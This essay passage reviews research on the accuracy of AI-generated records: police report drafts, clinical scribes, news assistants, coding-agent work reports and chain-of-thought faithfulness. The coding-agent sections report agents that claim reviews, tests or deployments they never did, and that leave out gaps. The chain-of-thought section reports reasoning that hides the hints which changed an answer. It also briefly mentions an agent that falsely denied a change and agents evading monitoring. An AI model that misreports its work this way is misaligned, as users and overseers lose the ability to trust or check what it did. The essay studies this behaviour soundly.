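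The case for the scribes is stronger than the case for police drafts. The same review finds that AI-drafted notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them, although it calls the evidence mixed. In their first evaluation, the Dutch-speaking cardiologists spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit and could look at the patient instead of the keyboard. A larger study, which the ACLU cites through Adams, found a smaller saving of about 13 minutes in eight hours of scheduled appointments and no reduction in after-hours work. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that existing human-written records in intensive care are also prone to error, with missing data particularly common.

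A doctor is in a good position to check an AI scribe's notes, having just been in the room. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians found inventions and omissions infrequent and considered the tool safe as long as someone examined every note. But examining every note takes time, and clinicians can count only the errors they notice. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and formally rated 356 of them, fewer than one in twenty.

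### What assistants make of the news

An assistant usually has to find a source before it can answer a question about the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how well this works in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They had 22 media organisations in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and professional journalists reviewed the answers. According to the EBU, 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers.

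Most of Gemini's problems were with sourcing, meaning whether an answer correctly shows where its information came from, so the 76% does not mean that three-quarters of what it wrote was false. An answer can be true and still credit an article that does not support it, which leaves the reader without a way to check it. A companion guide from the EBU lists invented links and false claims about the availability of sources among the ways assistants fail.

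An account can match its source and still be wrong because the source is out of date. An assistant that names last year's minister may have copied the name correctly from last year's article, and readers can't tell from the answer that it used the wrong document. A police tool avoids this problem because it starts from the right recording.

The study found some improvement on an earlier one by the BBC, although the EBU warns that results from many publishers can't be compared directly with results from one. The companies have since replaced the models behind these assistants, so the percentages describe 2025 and may be too high or too low for today's products. The study also lacks a human baseline. The same journalists could have marked summaries by other journalists, without knowing who or what had written them, and some of the human summaries would have failed too.

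### What the signature vouches for

In each of these uses, a person is supposed to vouch for the finished text. An officer who writes his own report has to search his memory for every sentence, but to sign a draft he only has to find nothing wrong with it. The woman in the car park told him she had not seen the collision, but by evening he may not remember exactly what she said, and if a draft that reads well gets it wrong, he may not notice. His signature shows only that the sentence did not strike him as false, but a court will probably take it as evidence that he remembers the sentence to be true.

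Reading the draft may also change what the officer remembers. The ACLU believes no technical improvement could solve this contamination of memory. If the officer later testifies that the witness saw the van hit the car, he may be sincere, and questioning him will not reveal that he got the idea from the draft.

Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, told a conference that officers may check the first few AI drafts line by line but hardly read them after seeing dozens of good ones. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports that he advised departments to be able to prove who wrote a report, whether anyone reviewed it and how it was produced.

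To guard against inattention, Axon plants errors in the drafts for officers to find and delete. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes one in which a suspect clears himself with "a convincing alibi involving a time loop". Such errors catch an officer who doesn't read the draft, but do little to catch one who reads it without comparing it with what happened. He can delete the time loop and still leave in an invented threat that sounds like ordinary police work. In Warren, Michigan, where police were trying out the tool, officers have to write only 10% of the narrative themselves.

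Draft One does not keep the model's first draft. The officer copies the text into the report, and the draft disappears when he closes the window. EFF quotes an explanation that this is "by design". Without the draft, nobody can compare it with the recording to see what the model added, or with the final report to see what the officer changed. If the officer generates several drafts from one recording, nobody can later find out whether they differed.

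In a statement published in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replies that it copied the existing practice, in which departments keep only the final, approved report. It adds that the system does store the fact that an officer used the tool. The comparison only partly holds, because an officer's own rough draft comes from the same memory as his final report, and a lawyer can ask him about that memory. A model's draft has a different source, and once that draft is deleted, the officer can't reliably say which sentences were his.

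In November 2026 a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, ruled that he could not find probable cause, the reasonable grounds that an arrest requires, and released a man arrested for drunk driving. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, the arrest statement included a disclosure that an AI tool had helped to generate it and an assurance that all the facts came from the officer's own account. But that account was not in the file, so the commissioner could not tell what the tool had contributed. In a second case he gave an AI-assisted narrative limited weight for a similar reason. He also threw out the most serious charge in that case, for the separate reason that the facts alleged did not support it. The police in the second case know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised the issue.

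### Laws on disclosure and drafts

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when AI automatically drafts a police report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, according to the legal guide *SB 524*. Every page of such a report must name the program and state that AI wrote the report fully or in part, according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). The officer must sign the report to verify its contents. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, summarises the requirement that matters most for evidence: the department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on. Under the law, the draft does not count as the officer's statement.

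That last provision is sensible. Without it, a lawyer could present every correction as a contradiction, and officers would have a reason not to correct their drafts.

Disclosure alone would achieve much less. The Arizona drunk-driving statement included a disclosure, but the court learned from it only that some information was missing. The first draft could have answered the commissioner's question. But keeping the first draft doesn't preserve later attempts, so an officer who regenerates the text until he likes it could still leave a gap in the record.

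### Why courts trust ledgers more than stories

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. American courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. If a neighbour testifies that a woman told him about a collision, nobody in court can ask her whether she saw it or only heard it.

Courts admit routine business records, such as a delivery ledger. Under the federal rules, someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time, and the business must make such records as a regular practice. Courts trust these records because a firm depends on its ledger every day and would soon notice if it were wrong, and because the clerk who filled it in had no lawsuit in mind. A judge can still refuse a record that looks untrustworthy. A police officer knows that a report may support a prosecution,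 so in criminal cases the federal hearsay exception for public records does not cover what officers observed.

These rules protect a defendant mainly at trial, but a police report has most of its influence before then. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that the report is often the only official account of an incident and that it shapes decisions about detention and plea bargains. At that stage there may be no witness to question.

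Unlike a body-camera recording, the narrative that a model later writes from it is not a record. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules of the federal courts, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee considers AI output more like expert evidence, which a judge admits only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods.

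Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to AI output that a party presents without an expert. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts already face the problem, while others saw nothing yet to fix. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but did not send it forward. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the explanatory note, judges would also consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output. A tool that discards its drafts would do badly on all three.

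The rule may not go much further. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. When the committee heard from specialists on 15 October, they struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the whole project, Overley (2026) reports in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Ontario is moving faster. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) expects the province's new civil rules shortly. They would require parties to disclose the AI system and prompts used to generate evidence.

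Even if Rule 707 passed, it would probably not apply to the narrative about the car park. It covers only output that would count as expert evidence if a person gave it, such as a program's judgement that two paintings are by the same artist. An ordinary witness who saw a van hit a car could say so without any expertise.

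## What agents say they did, compared with their logs

A police officer who signs a draft report was at least present at the events it describes, but someone who leaves a coding agent to do a job may see none of the work. Suppose the job is to repair a booking website that shows the wrong dates. The agent writes that it will read the file that handles dates, correct it and run the tests. It reads and corrects the file but doesn't run the tests. It then tells the user that it has done all three and that the tests all pass.

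This job produces three texts. The plan sets out what the agent intends to do, the log lists what it did, and the work report is its closing message to the user. The model writes the plan and the report, and it could have written either one regardless of what happened in between. The same is true of the reasoning that many models write along the way. The surrounding software writes the log, adding a line whenever it opens a file or runs a command for the model. Here the log has one line for the reading and one for the correction, but none for the tests, because no tests ran.

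A log is usually the best evidence of whether an agent opened a file or ran a command, provided no one has altered it. It shows that a file's contents reached the model's context, but not how the model interpreted them.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test in which agents do one of five reviewing jobs. They audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of a company's infrastructure, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, or turn a software team's backlog into a plan for its next stretch of work. Each job has between 100 and 519 files. The researchers broke no tools and withheld no files, and the material for each job fitted into the context of all eight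 commercial models they tested. They asked each agent to explain how it had scoped the review. They also planted one to four serious defects in each job, including a backup program that fails but reports success.

The scoring was lenient. An agent counted as having "touched" a file if even one line unique to that file reached its context, including through a search. Reading by a subagent, a separate model run that the agent gives part of the work, also counted. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, making 1,140 runs in total. Software used the logs to identify which files each agent had touched. A model judge then read the agent's report and decided whether it disclosed any gap.

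| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Agent left files out and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Agent left files out and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Agent left files out and claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

In 622 of the 774 incomplete reviews, the model either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of review misleading, which puts the misleading share at 80.4%. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In a follow-up experiment with six of the models, each company's more capable models were no more likely than its less capable ones to disclose a gap when they left one.

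Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Unread text explains most of the difference, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had reached their context and 1.8% when they had not. Some of the difference may come from pooling five jobs of unequal difficulty. The false claim doesn't cause the misses, but a user who reads that an agent has reviewed the whole payments service has no reason to look again. Agents that admitted a gap warned their users, although they missed even more defects.

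Agents that touched every file still missed about a third of the defects, partly because reading one line of a file counted as touching it. In 17.8% of these runs, the agent had read less than half of the text. Agents also missed defects in text they had been given. When the researchers gave a model one file with a faulty proof, some of its reports described the proof that a textbook would contain instead of the one in the file. These reports restated the faulty step in its correct form, certified the proof, and stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any.

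### What a claim of full review is worth

The table allows a rough answer to what a user most wants to know, which is how often a claim of full review was true. The judge did not record how many of the 366 complete runs claimed to be complete. If all of them did, there were 366 true claims and 409 false ones, and

366 / (366 + 409) ≈ 0.47.

So such a claim was true at most 47% of the time, even if reading one line of a file counts as reading the file.

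That figure should not be applied to agents in general. It depends heavily on how often agents finish the job, and Smyth and colleagues chose large, tangled collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they weighted each job equally, however often people ask for such work. The ratio that the first section introduced for weighing evidence is safer to use. Agents claimed a full review in 52.8% of incomplete runs and at most 100% of complete ones, so the claim was at most about 1.9 times as likely after a complete run. A user of these agents should have thought a complete review 32% likely before reading the report, and the claim could raise that to at most 47%.

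Suppose instead that the jobs are short and the agent completes 95% of them, but that it overclaims at the same rate on the rest. A claim of full completion is then true up to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.528) ≈ 97%

of the time. The user can rely on the agent's work in that case, but the report has added only two percentage points to what she already had reason to believe.

Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 39 others, so at most 55% of its claims to have touched every file were true. Gemini 3.1 Pro made that claim in 22 of its 40 runs, and it was false every time. Nobody gave the same jobs to human reviewers, some of whom would probably also say they had reviewed all 519 documents without opening every one.

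### Reports that drift toward the plan

Smyth and colleagues gave their agents artificial tasks, but in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from developers who agreed to share them. To compare plans, logs and reports, the researchers reduced each to a sequence of action types: reading, writing, executing a command, using the network, organising the work, and anything else.

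Their measures rely on the longest common subsequence, LCS, which is the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, whether or not other steps come in between. If P is the plan, L the log and R the report, and |P| is the number of steps in P, then

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|,

omission = 1 − (number of actions in L that some claim in R refers to)/|L|,

repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|.

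Divergence is the share of the plan that does not appear in the log in the planned order. Omission is the share of the agent's actions that the report leaves out. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log, as if the agent had changed its account afterwards to fit the plan.

For the booking website, the plan and the report both contain read, write and test, but the log contains only read and write. (Running tests counts as executing a command.) Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The report mentions both actions in the log, so omission is 1 − 2/2 = 0. All three steps in the report are in the plan but only two are in the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = +1/3. A report can therefore have a perfect score for omission and still be false about what the user most needs to know, which here is whether the tests were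 run.

If the agent had used a command to search the test files instead of running them, the log would still show read, write, execute. Divergence and repair would both be zero, and the claim that the tests pass would be just as baseless. In one very similar session, the report stated that all tests passed, but every command in the log was a search through test files. Another report announced a new pull request, a proposed change that waits for others to review it, but the log contained no command to create one.

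On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. This figure is low mainly because work reports are short and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. "I updated the twelve configuration files" would count as a reference to a single edit. A typical session had 59 actions and four claims, so a typical report could not have covered more than about 7%.

In the 2,327 sessions with a usable plan, log and report, the median repair score was exactly zero, and 38.7% of scores were positive, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). Allowing for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed this pattern.

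The agents may not have consulted their plans when they wrote their reports. Most plans and most reports on programming describe roughly the same steps of reading, writing and testing. If an agent reports those steps every time, both divergence and repair will rise when the log contains no tests, even if the plan had no influence on the report. Comparing each report with plans from other sessions as well as its own would help separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, the report depends less on the log when the work took an unexpected turn.

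Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, but reported that their method failed. When simple matching rules could not place a claim, a small model judged whether the log supported it. A human then judged 99 of those claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The human found 63 of them unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those 63. It had rejected only 7 of the 36 claims that the human accepted. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, and they regard that figure as a minimum because the model's errors favoured the agents.

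### What developers notice

A less direct method is to look for moments when a developer objects. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to find such moments in 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which something had gone wrong between developer and agent. In 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by declaring it finished too early. Even if each of those happened in a different session, developers caught a false report in fewer than one session in five.

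The share of episodes that involved misreporting grew over time, but episodes became less frequent overall. Inaccurate reports may therefore also have become rarer, but more slowly than other faults. The count also leaves out false reports that nobody questioned, which may be the more serious ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users said that the failures they considered most severe were also the hardest to notice.

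*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) avoided this problem by checking reports whether or not anyone had complained. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, took one report from each where they could, and compared the claims in 435 work reports with the records that preceded them. They called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

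Most of the individual claims were still faithful. Yang and colleagues also built a program to detect unfaithful claims and tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports. Its reported scores imply that about 480 of the claims, or a fifth, were unfaithful. As with the sentences in doctors' notes, the error rate is much higher for whole reports than for single claims, because a report contains several claims and any of them can be wrong.

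The 37% can't be generalized to all coding agents, because the developers in SWE-chat volunteered to publish their logs and are probably keener on agents than most. Each session also contributed only one report, however many it contained. The true share among these reports could be higher, because a report stayed in the total even if some of its claims couldn't be checked. The session studies also support one another less strongly than they seem to, because two of them use SWE-chat alone, and Tang and colleagues drew more than a quarter of their sessions from it.

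To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues studied cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted a mistake. Models often give way when a user objects, so the admissions could also be false, and the researchers checked them against the original records. They could settle 339 of the 395 claims this way. In 69% of the 339, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had usually done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place and the pull request was unchanged. Another sent off a repair to a website and reported that the site was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version.

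In smaller groups of claims, agents misreported something they had observed, credited a result to the wrong source or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had added only four tasks, for a total of 10. Resolving a case took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of the agent's recorded time, though some cases took far longer.

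An agent can give a false answer when asked directly what it did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents, when asked, falsely denied making a particular change.

### Papers that describe experiments nobody ran

Agents can now also run experiments and report them in scientific papers, whose readers are even less likely to open the log. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas that would extend their own work. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every idea, and 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

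This standard is strict because one fault is enough to fail a paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the papers failed 469 of 2,376 individual checks, or about a fifth. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the log showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions where there had been nine. More than half of the checks comparing a paper's description with the agent's code found a mismatch. The papers hardly ever failed checks for outright cheating, such as typing a desired result directly into the code.

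The judge in the original study was GPT-6 Astra, which also wrote 15 of the papers and had by far the best result, with 11 passes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark 30 of the papers again. The papers by OpenAI's models still did best, which is evidence against simple favouritism. But Claude passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the number of papers counted as honest depends a good deal on the judge.

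Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced 211 reported results by hand. They found no proper support for 53, although 47 of those 53 numbers appeared in the agent's files, attached to something else. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

| What the number stood for in the paper | Where it appeared in the files |
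|---|---|
| Error of the new method, 0.045 | The spread of results in a different run |
| Accuracy of the new method, 0.9992 | The older method it was meant to improve on |
| Growth in the number of quantum gates, a factor of 1.57 | A line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |
| Result of a component, 0.1000 | A setting in a configuration file |

The researchers' own control makes their conclusion, that agents mostly misplace real numbers and seldom invent them, less certain. They altered reported numbers slightly, so that the new values were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. If an agent had made up all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would be expected to match, which is what the researchers found. The first two rows of the table look like real mix-ups because the source is close in meaning to the claim, but the match for 1.57 seconds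 could easily be a coincidence.

If the 0.9992 did come from the older method, it is a real result from the wrong experiment. Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check. Between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed it, and the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in one agent's files.

### Why the reports go wrong

Smyth and colleagues take most seriously the explanation that training rewards the appearance of success. Companies improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores many attempts at a task and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A grader that relies on the agent's final message can't always distinguish finished work from work that is only described as finished. Suppose an honest report of partial work gets half a point, a claim of full completion gets one point if the grader accepts it, and a false claim that the grader catches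 gets nothing. If the grader catches fewer than half of the false claims, they score higher on average than honest reports. The model judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study caught 26 of 63 false claims, or 41%.

OpenAI's model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three later OpenAI models, all versions of GPT-5.6, and found that 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. The training was clearly not sufficient, though it may have helped, since nobody knows how these models would have behaved without it.

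The same habit can form even if the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are short, an agent may complete all of them, and then "do the work and report it" earns the same reward as "report that the work is done". The difference appears only later, on a job with 519 documents. Smyth and colleagues also mention this possibility, but their experiments can't show whether the habit came from this or from grader mistakes.

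Long jobs may also lead to less accurate reports because the model no longer has the full record of its work. When a job outgrows the context window, agent software commonly replaces the earlier steps with a summary, and the model writes its report from that. The summary can easily omit details such as which test ran on which version. An agent that takes up the work in a new session likewise depends on notes from the previous one, and can repeat a false claim from those notes in its own report. Neither problem can be the main cause of overclaiming in OverclaimBench, where the files fitted into the context window.

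Subagents introduce a similar gap, because the main agent often sees only the summary that a subagent returns. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 further reviews in which they required or forbade subagents. With subagents, the agents touched more files and found 69.6% of the planted defects instead of 49.9%. Fewer reviews were incomplete (195 instead of 342), but a larger share of the incomplete reviews had misleading reports (93.8% instead of 80.7%). Delegation still helped the average user, because the share of all reviews with a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%. The experiment does not show how many of the false claims came from subagents.

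### What a short report may leave out

A summary has to omit things. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concede that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. A developer who asked an agent to get the dates on a website working probably doesn't want to read about 59 separate steps, and may not care in what order the agent opened the files. The finding that reports mention one action in eleven is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

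But the reply doesn't cover every omission. An omission matters if the reader would decide differently if she knew about it. A manager about to release a payments service would want to know that the agent never opened a third of the files, and one sentence would be enough to tell her. In OverclaimBench, the user had also asked how the agent scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention the unopened files had failed to answer a question. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. The researchers suggested saying that the plugin had started with the stand-in but that starting it in the real program still had to be checked, which is hardly longer than the false assurance.

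Counting only false statements would also reward agents for leaving out what they didn't do. Grok 4.6 claimed a full review in just 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models. In another 54 it did not mention that anything was missing, so about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews were still misleading. A company that trained its agents only to avoid false claims might get more of these omissions. Yang and colleagues propose scoring a report separately from the work, and marking down excessive caution as well as overstatement. One of their agents reported that it had added an explanatory note in seven places on a website, but in one of them it had only prepared the code. To correct the report well, the agent would name that place. If it withdrew the whole claim instead, the user would not learn about the six notes it did add.

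## The reasoning a model writes before it answers

A log can show that an agent never ran the tests it reported, but it doesn't list the steps by which a model arrives at an answer. Many models write something that looks like such a list before they answer. In this text, called a chain of thought, the model sets out facts, tries ideas and works towards a conclusion. Companies train so-called reasoning models to do this at length. People naturally read a chain of thought as an account of why the model gave its answer. It is a more plausible account than a reason the model gives afterwards, because it comes before the answer and can influence it.

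### How the text can influence the answer

Suppose somebody asks a model for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that 5² + 12² = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. When it adds up the sides, the 13 is already in its context, where the model can refer back to it. If a researcher changed the 13 to 14 before the addition and the model then wrote 31, that would show that the written step was part of the cause of the answer.

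For each token, a model carries out many calculations side by side, and only the token reaches the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal activity represented Texas before it answered Austin, but the word "Texas" never appeared in its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working out the perimeter of a triangle. The model miscalculates the third side as 16 and then, without noting any correction, adds 13 to the other two sides and gets 30. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33, so the correct answer must have come from something outside them. The model may have seen this triangle so often in training that it would write 30 whatever the previous line said.

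Barez and his co-authors set four conditions for a chain of thought to explain an answer. Each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every important cause (though not every internal calculation), and the reasoning must be sound. The fourth condition is harder to justify, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning. They concede that this condition is not strict.

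### The hint test

The usual way to check whether a chain of thought leaves out an important cause is to add a cause on purpose and look for it in the text. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers C. She asks again, but this time adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, which is wrong. If the model still answers C, she drops the case. If it switches to B, she takes it that the hint changed the answer and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the professor. The score is

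(switched cases whose text acknowledges the hint) / (all cases that switched to the hinted answer).

The score can be slightly unfair to the model. Any extra sentence can change an uncertain answer, and some of those changes will be to B by chance. The researcher then penalizes the model for not mentioning the professor, even though the mention of him didn't cause the change.

Turpin and co-authors introduced this kind of test in 2023 with a subtler influence. In one version, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. In their explanations, the models justified whichever answer they had picked and never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and co-authors at Anthropic used explicit hints, which are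 much easier to put into words, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five put the hint into words and produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly mattered; for example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B each have 32 billion weights but scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

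DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and co-authors had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his judge used a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so the difference between the two figures isn't evidence that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

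Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less than someone who also reads the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, in both places in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used them in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. The word lists included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the hint, so the true share of reasoning that acknowledges the hint is probably lower.

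### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Whether a text counts as acknowledging a hint depends heavily on who or what judges it. For *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young had three classifiers sort the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. A program that looked for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", counted 74.4% as faithful. A second method used the same patterns and passed whatever they missed to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The panel could only add to the program's count, so the second figure could not be lower than the first. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, counted 69.7% as faithful. The 74.4% figure is the least certain of the three, because it fits the paper's results by model but not its results by kind of hint, which average about 82%.

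The gap between the second method and Claude Sonnet 4 is 12.9 percentage points overall, but it varies greatly with the hint.

| What the hint said | Switched answers | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model itself chose this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
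| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods gave different verdicts on 2,768 cases, or 27%, but many of these differences cancelled out in the totals. They also ranked the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by the other.

The gap is largest for the professor hint. The patterns and panel accepted 883 texts that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only two that it accepted. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis of the chemistry, it also arrives at B. The patterns match the mention of the professor, so the text is counted as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 was supposed to decide whether the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer, and this text gives the chemistry as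 the reason.

Young considers both readings defensible, and which one to use depends on what the reader wants to know. A mention of the professor's opinion is enough to warn her that it was in the prompt. But if she wants to know why the model chose B, the text is misleading. The model had answered C before the opinion was added to the prompt, so the statement that it reached B independently is probably false, and may reassure her more than no mention of the opinion would.

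Claude Sonnet 4 was the stricter judge overall, but not in every case. When one model wrote that D seemed "most consistent with the expected format", Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this as a reference to an answer key in the question's data, though hardly any reader would learn from that sentence that there was a key. No human labelled any of the cases, so neither method has an independent check.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a model's written reasoning can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. They object that the test relies on the assumption that a model's internal computation can be written out as a step-by-step story. A hint could, for instance, lead a model to try a different formula, which then produces the answer. The written calculation would be a real cause of the answer even though the text never mentioned the hint. That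 is a good reason not to call the text false, but it still omits the hint, the only thing that would explain why the answer changed.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Hint tests can show that a model's reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer. Researchers can also test the causes the reasoning does give by removing or changing them and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023 Lanham and co-authors cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they also found that a model with 13 billion weights depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger models did. A plausible explanation is that the larger models could already answer many of the questions without it.

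Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which the answer settles. They cut each chain of thought after its first sentence, after its second, and so on, and each time made the model answer at once. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after i sentences, sentence i contributes

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,

and the sentence with the largest Δ is the "commitment boundary". Every chain has a largest jump by definition, so the interesting result is how large it was. In gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Most answers therefore settled suddenly, often in a single sentence.

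The models kept writing after they had settled on an answer. Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model from Google, often settled after 13–23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Young cites work by Ye and colleagues that puts the point where further text loses influence later, at 70–85%. Before settling, models sometimes became confident in one answer and then replaced it, which suggests that the early text influenced the final answer. Afterward, they often questioned or rechecked an answer that no longer changed.

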